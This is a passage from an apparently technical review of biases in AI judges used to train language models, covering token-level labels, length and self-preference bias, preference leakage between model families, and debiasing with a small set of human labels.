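No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, so for now there are only arguments about it. A good test would be to train two policies with the same biased annotator, one on its token labels and one on its overall scores, and compare their behavior on new prompts.

Token labels may pass on more of a judge's biases than whole-response scores do, because noise can hide a small bias in the scores. Suppose an annotator dislikes the word "probably" and labels it −1 wherever it appears. A judge with the same dislike, scoring whole responses, takes 0.2 off any response that contains the word, while scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 1. If 30 responses in 100 contain "probably", the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of about 0.22, so detecting the judge's dislike would take around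 a thousand responses. The token label penalises the word from the first response that contains it, so token labels can speed up the learning of the annotator's bad preferences as well as the good ones.

Wording also tends to carry over between topics, because "probably" looks the same in an answer about Rome as in one about medicine. But a wrong label on "1987" should mostly affect answers about the Berlin Wall, unless the annotator makes similar mistakes about a whole class of dates.

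A model trained on word-level labels may inherit less of its judge's bias because people can inspect and correct the labels. Software can list every word with its average label. If "probably" received −1 in 280 of its 300 appearances, a developer can read some of them, decide that the word was harmless and reset those labels to zero without changing the others. To correct the same bias in whole-response scores, someone has to suspect the word first and then estimate its effect.

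But this can't reveal an error that the annotator always overlooks, because there are no marks to list. It also works better for quotations with reasons than for Grad2Reward's scores, which measure a token's influence on the judge, not its quality. Token labels probably make a bias in wording both faster to learn and easier to find, so the outcome would depend on whether anyone checks the labels for it.

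### Length and self-preference

Yue and Vance built or selected graders with known errors. Ordinary judges also have biases, and recent measurements show that these are still large. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for which model wrote it. Some of the longer answers may really have been better, and the doctors who could settle this haven't finished their review.

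A model trained with a judge can pick up such a preference as a habit. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with five judges and one set of rubrics. Before training, 4% of its responses reached 4,000 characters. The table shows the results for four of the judges.

| Judge during training | Responses reaching 4,000 characters |
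|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% |

A length penalty brought GPT-4o mini's figure down to 0.2% without lowering the policy's score. Developers can therefore remove a bias with little loss in performance if they know about it and can measure it.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

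$$\text{bias} = (\text{average rank from the other judges}) - (\text{rank from the model that wrote it})$$

If a judge ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges place it fourth on average, its bias is 2. Every judge had a positive bias, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average of 1.22. They can't all have been right, since eight answers can't all deserve a higher place in the same ranking. The judges didn't know which model wrote each answer, and revealing the names reduced the bias slightly.

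The preference extends to other models in the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four older open-weight families, with no judge scoring its own text. Answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Judges assigned each token of text from their own family about twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other text, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This is a concern for Gorbett and Shirazi's method, which uses a verifier's token probabilities directly as rewards.

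Other studies found less bias toward a judge's own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured family preferences of +3.8, +2.6 and −2.8 points, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in three families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, checked whether judges reported fewer failures for their own family than for others and found no strong pattern. But that comparison doesn't separate bias from answer quality. When Awuni and colleagues made a similar comparison, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi, the weakest family, looked neutral, but the two had the same bias when the answers were held fixed.

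The most relevant result for token labels comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which found that judges favoured their own outputs even when ruling on one criterion at a time. Splitting a judgement into criteria evidently doesn't remove the bias, though each criterion still applies to a whole response rather than to individual tokens.

### Preference leakage between related models

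A judge may also favour a model that learned from one of the judge's relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained two copies of the same student model on answers from two different generators, then had both generators judge the students against each other. If $W_{ij}$ is student $i$'s win rate according to judge $j$, the student's excess with its own generator is

$$\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}, \qquad \bar W_i = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

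and the leakage score is the average excess of the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons with its own generator as judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%.

The table shows average scores for students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the generators.

| Judge, and how the student learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model as the generator, student imitates its answers | 23.6% |
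| Same series (for example GPT-4 Turbo), student imitates | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series (for example GPT-3.5), student imitates | 2.8% |
| Same model as the generator, student learns from its preferences with DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to AI feedback, and it suggests that labels leak much less than text does. Methods that train on an annotator's rewritten text, as FIGA does, may therefore pass on more of the annotator's style than methods that use only its labels. Leakage also depends on the pair of models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none.

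The judges mostly couldn't tell which answers came from their own students, so the preference didn't depend on recognising them. A small classifier, however, could identify the student 82% of the time. Having another model paraphrase the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. But on a separate set of comparisons labelled by people, paraphrasing slightly raised Li and colleagues' measure of biased errors. Adjusting the judge's output using a held-out set worked best there, cutting the measure from 17.8 to 7.3.

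Leakage matters most for evaluation when related models supply both the training labels and the test scores, as GPT-4 did for TLCR.

### Counting rejections by category

Yue and Vance recommend an audit before training. Developers sample the untrained policy many times on each question and keep the answers on which the samples almost always agree. Most of these answers are correct, so a judge that rejects most of them in one category probably has a blind spot there. In their data, the strict judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with about 40% to 46% overall. After training, developers should also break refusals down by category.

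A random spot check is a poor substitute. In the strict experiment, four rejected answers among 750 questions were enough to make Llama give up most of the former-state capitals. A random check of 50 verdicts would have about a 75% chance of missing all four, and finding one wouldn't reveal a pattern.

The audit depends on choosing the right categories. The dataset's own category for capitals had the lowest rejection rate of the ten that Yue and Vance compared, at 18%, because most of its questions were about familiar countries. That low overall rate hid the problem with questions about former states. Yue and Vance found the problem by reading the rejections, and only then built the test that showed it.

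The counts also worked better for extreme judges. For Llama, the correlation between a category's rejection rate and later refusals in that category was 0.65 at the strict setting but only 0.14 at the matched setting, which a developer would be more likely to choose.

### Annotators from different families

Using an annotator unrelated to the policy or the final judge should reduce leakage and family preference, but it doesn't remove mistakes that models share. When one of Yue and Vance's strict judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A vote across model families therefore has the same weakness as CAPO's vote over one model's critiques, although different models should share fewer mistakes.

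Averaging two judges didn't beat the better one in Liu and colleagues' experiments either. On medical questions, the policy scored 0.296 with Gemini alone, 0.338 with DeepSeek alone and 0.307 with their average. Ignoring the responses on which the two disagreed most raised the score with averaging to 0.347. This gain is uncertain because the results were erratic. On a smaller test set, ignoring 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring 2% lowered it to 0.273.

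Discarding responses on which the judges disagree can't catch a bias they share, because that bias leads them to the same labels. It can also remove a response in which one judge flagged a danger that the other missed.

Yue and Vance found that a policy can learn to abstain without a judge. For each question, they took 32 samples from the model before training and rewarded the policy for giving the answer that at least 20 of them agreed on, or for abstaining if there was no such answer. On average, this scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, and the policies abstained on only about one in ten of the former-state capitals they had known. The method did worse for Qwen on one dataset, where the model was often confident and wrong. It can't correct such errors, and setting the threshold well requires some labelled answers.

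### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Human labels can reveal errors that all the models share, but they are expensive. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a small number of them to estimate the AI labels' bias and subtract it. Their debiased version of DPO has the loss

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{AI}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{human}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\big]$$

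where $\ell$ is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair of responses, $\hat z$ is the AI's preference and $z$ is a person's. The first term uses $N$ pairs with AI labels. The second uses $n$ pairs with both kinds of label and measures how much the loss changes when the AI's choice replaces the person's. The weight $w_i$ corrects for any difference between the models that wrote the two sets of responses, by comparing how probable each pair is under them.

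Suppose, for example, that a judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, the judge chooses the longer answer 70% of the time and people choose it 55% of the time. Subtracting this 15-point difference from the judge's 70% on the 10,000 pairs gives a corrected estimate of 55%. The 500 human labels alone also give 55%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the judge and the people disagree on only 15% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points. If they disagree on 40%, its standard error is 2.8 points, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone.

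Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible:

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w-w\rVert\right]\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement between the AI and people, $v$ measures how complex the set of possible policies is, $\beta$ is DPO's constant, and $\lVert \hat w-w\rVert$ is the error in the estimated weights. Fewer human labels are needed when the AI and people agree more.

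The proof assumes that human choices follow the formula that ordinary reward models use, that at least one policy in the available set fits those choices, and that the set has limited complexity. It also assumes that response probabilities and weights never fall below $\epsilon$. A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so the bound gives little practical guidance for long answers. A second method, DIPO, drops the formula for human choices and directly estimates how often people would prefer the new policy's responses. Its bound multiplies the judge's error by the error in the weights, so getting either one right helps a great deal.

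In the main experiments, the "AI" labels were correct labels with 40% flipped at random, and 20% of the pairs also kept their true labels. On summaries, the corrected method won 78.8% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 65.0% for DPO on the mixed labels and 80.4% for DPO with every label correct. But random flips don't consistently favour one kind of response, unlike a bias towards length or a related model's style. The paper also doesn't report DPO on the truly labelled 20% alone, which would be a strong competitor when 40% of the AI labels are wrong.

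A more realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B as the annotator and Qwen3-30B in place of people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs, and the correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%. Because Qwen3-30B also judged the results, the test shows that the correction moves a policy towards the reference labeller. The correction would not remove any bias the two models share.

Small categories are also a problem. If people had checked a random 20% of Yue and Vance's training questions, the sample would have contained only two or three of the twelve former-state answers. The correction would be right on average but very noisy for that category. Developers could use an audit to decide where to collect more human labels, provided they then weight the extra examples to match the original mix of questions.

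Xia and colleagues tested the correction only on preferences between whole responses. Applying it to token labels would require human marks as the reference. The four people in CH-Wang and colleagues' study hardly agreed on which passages to mark, so subtracting the difference between an annotator's marks and one person's could replace the annotator's bias with that person's habits.
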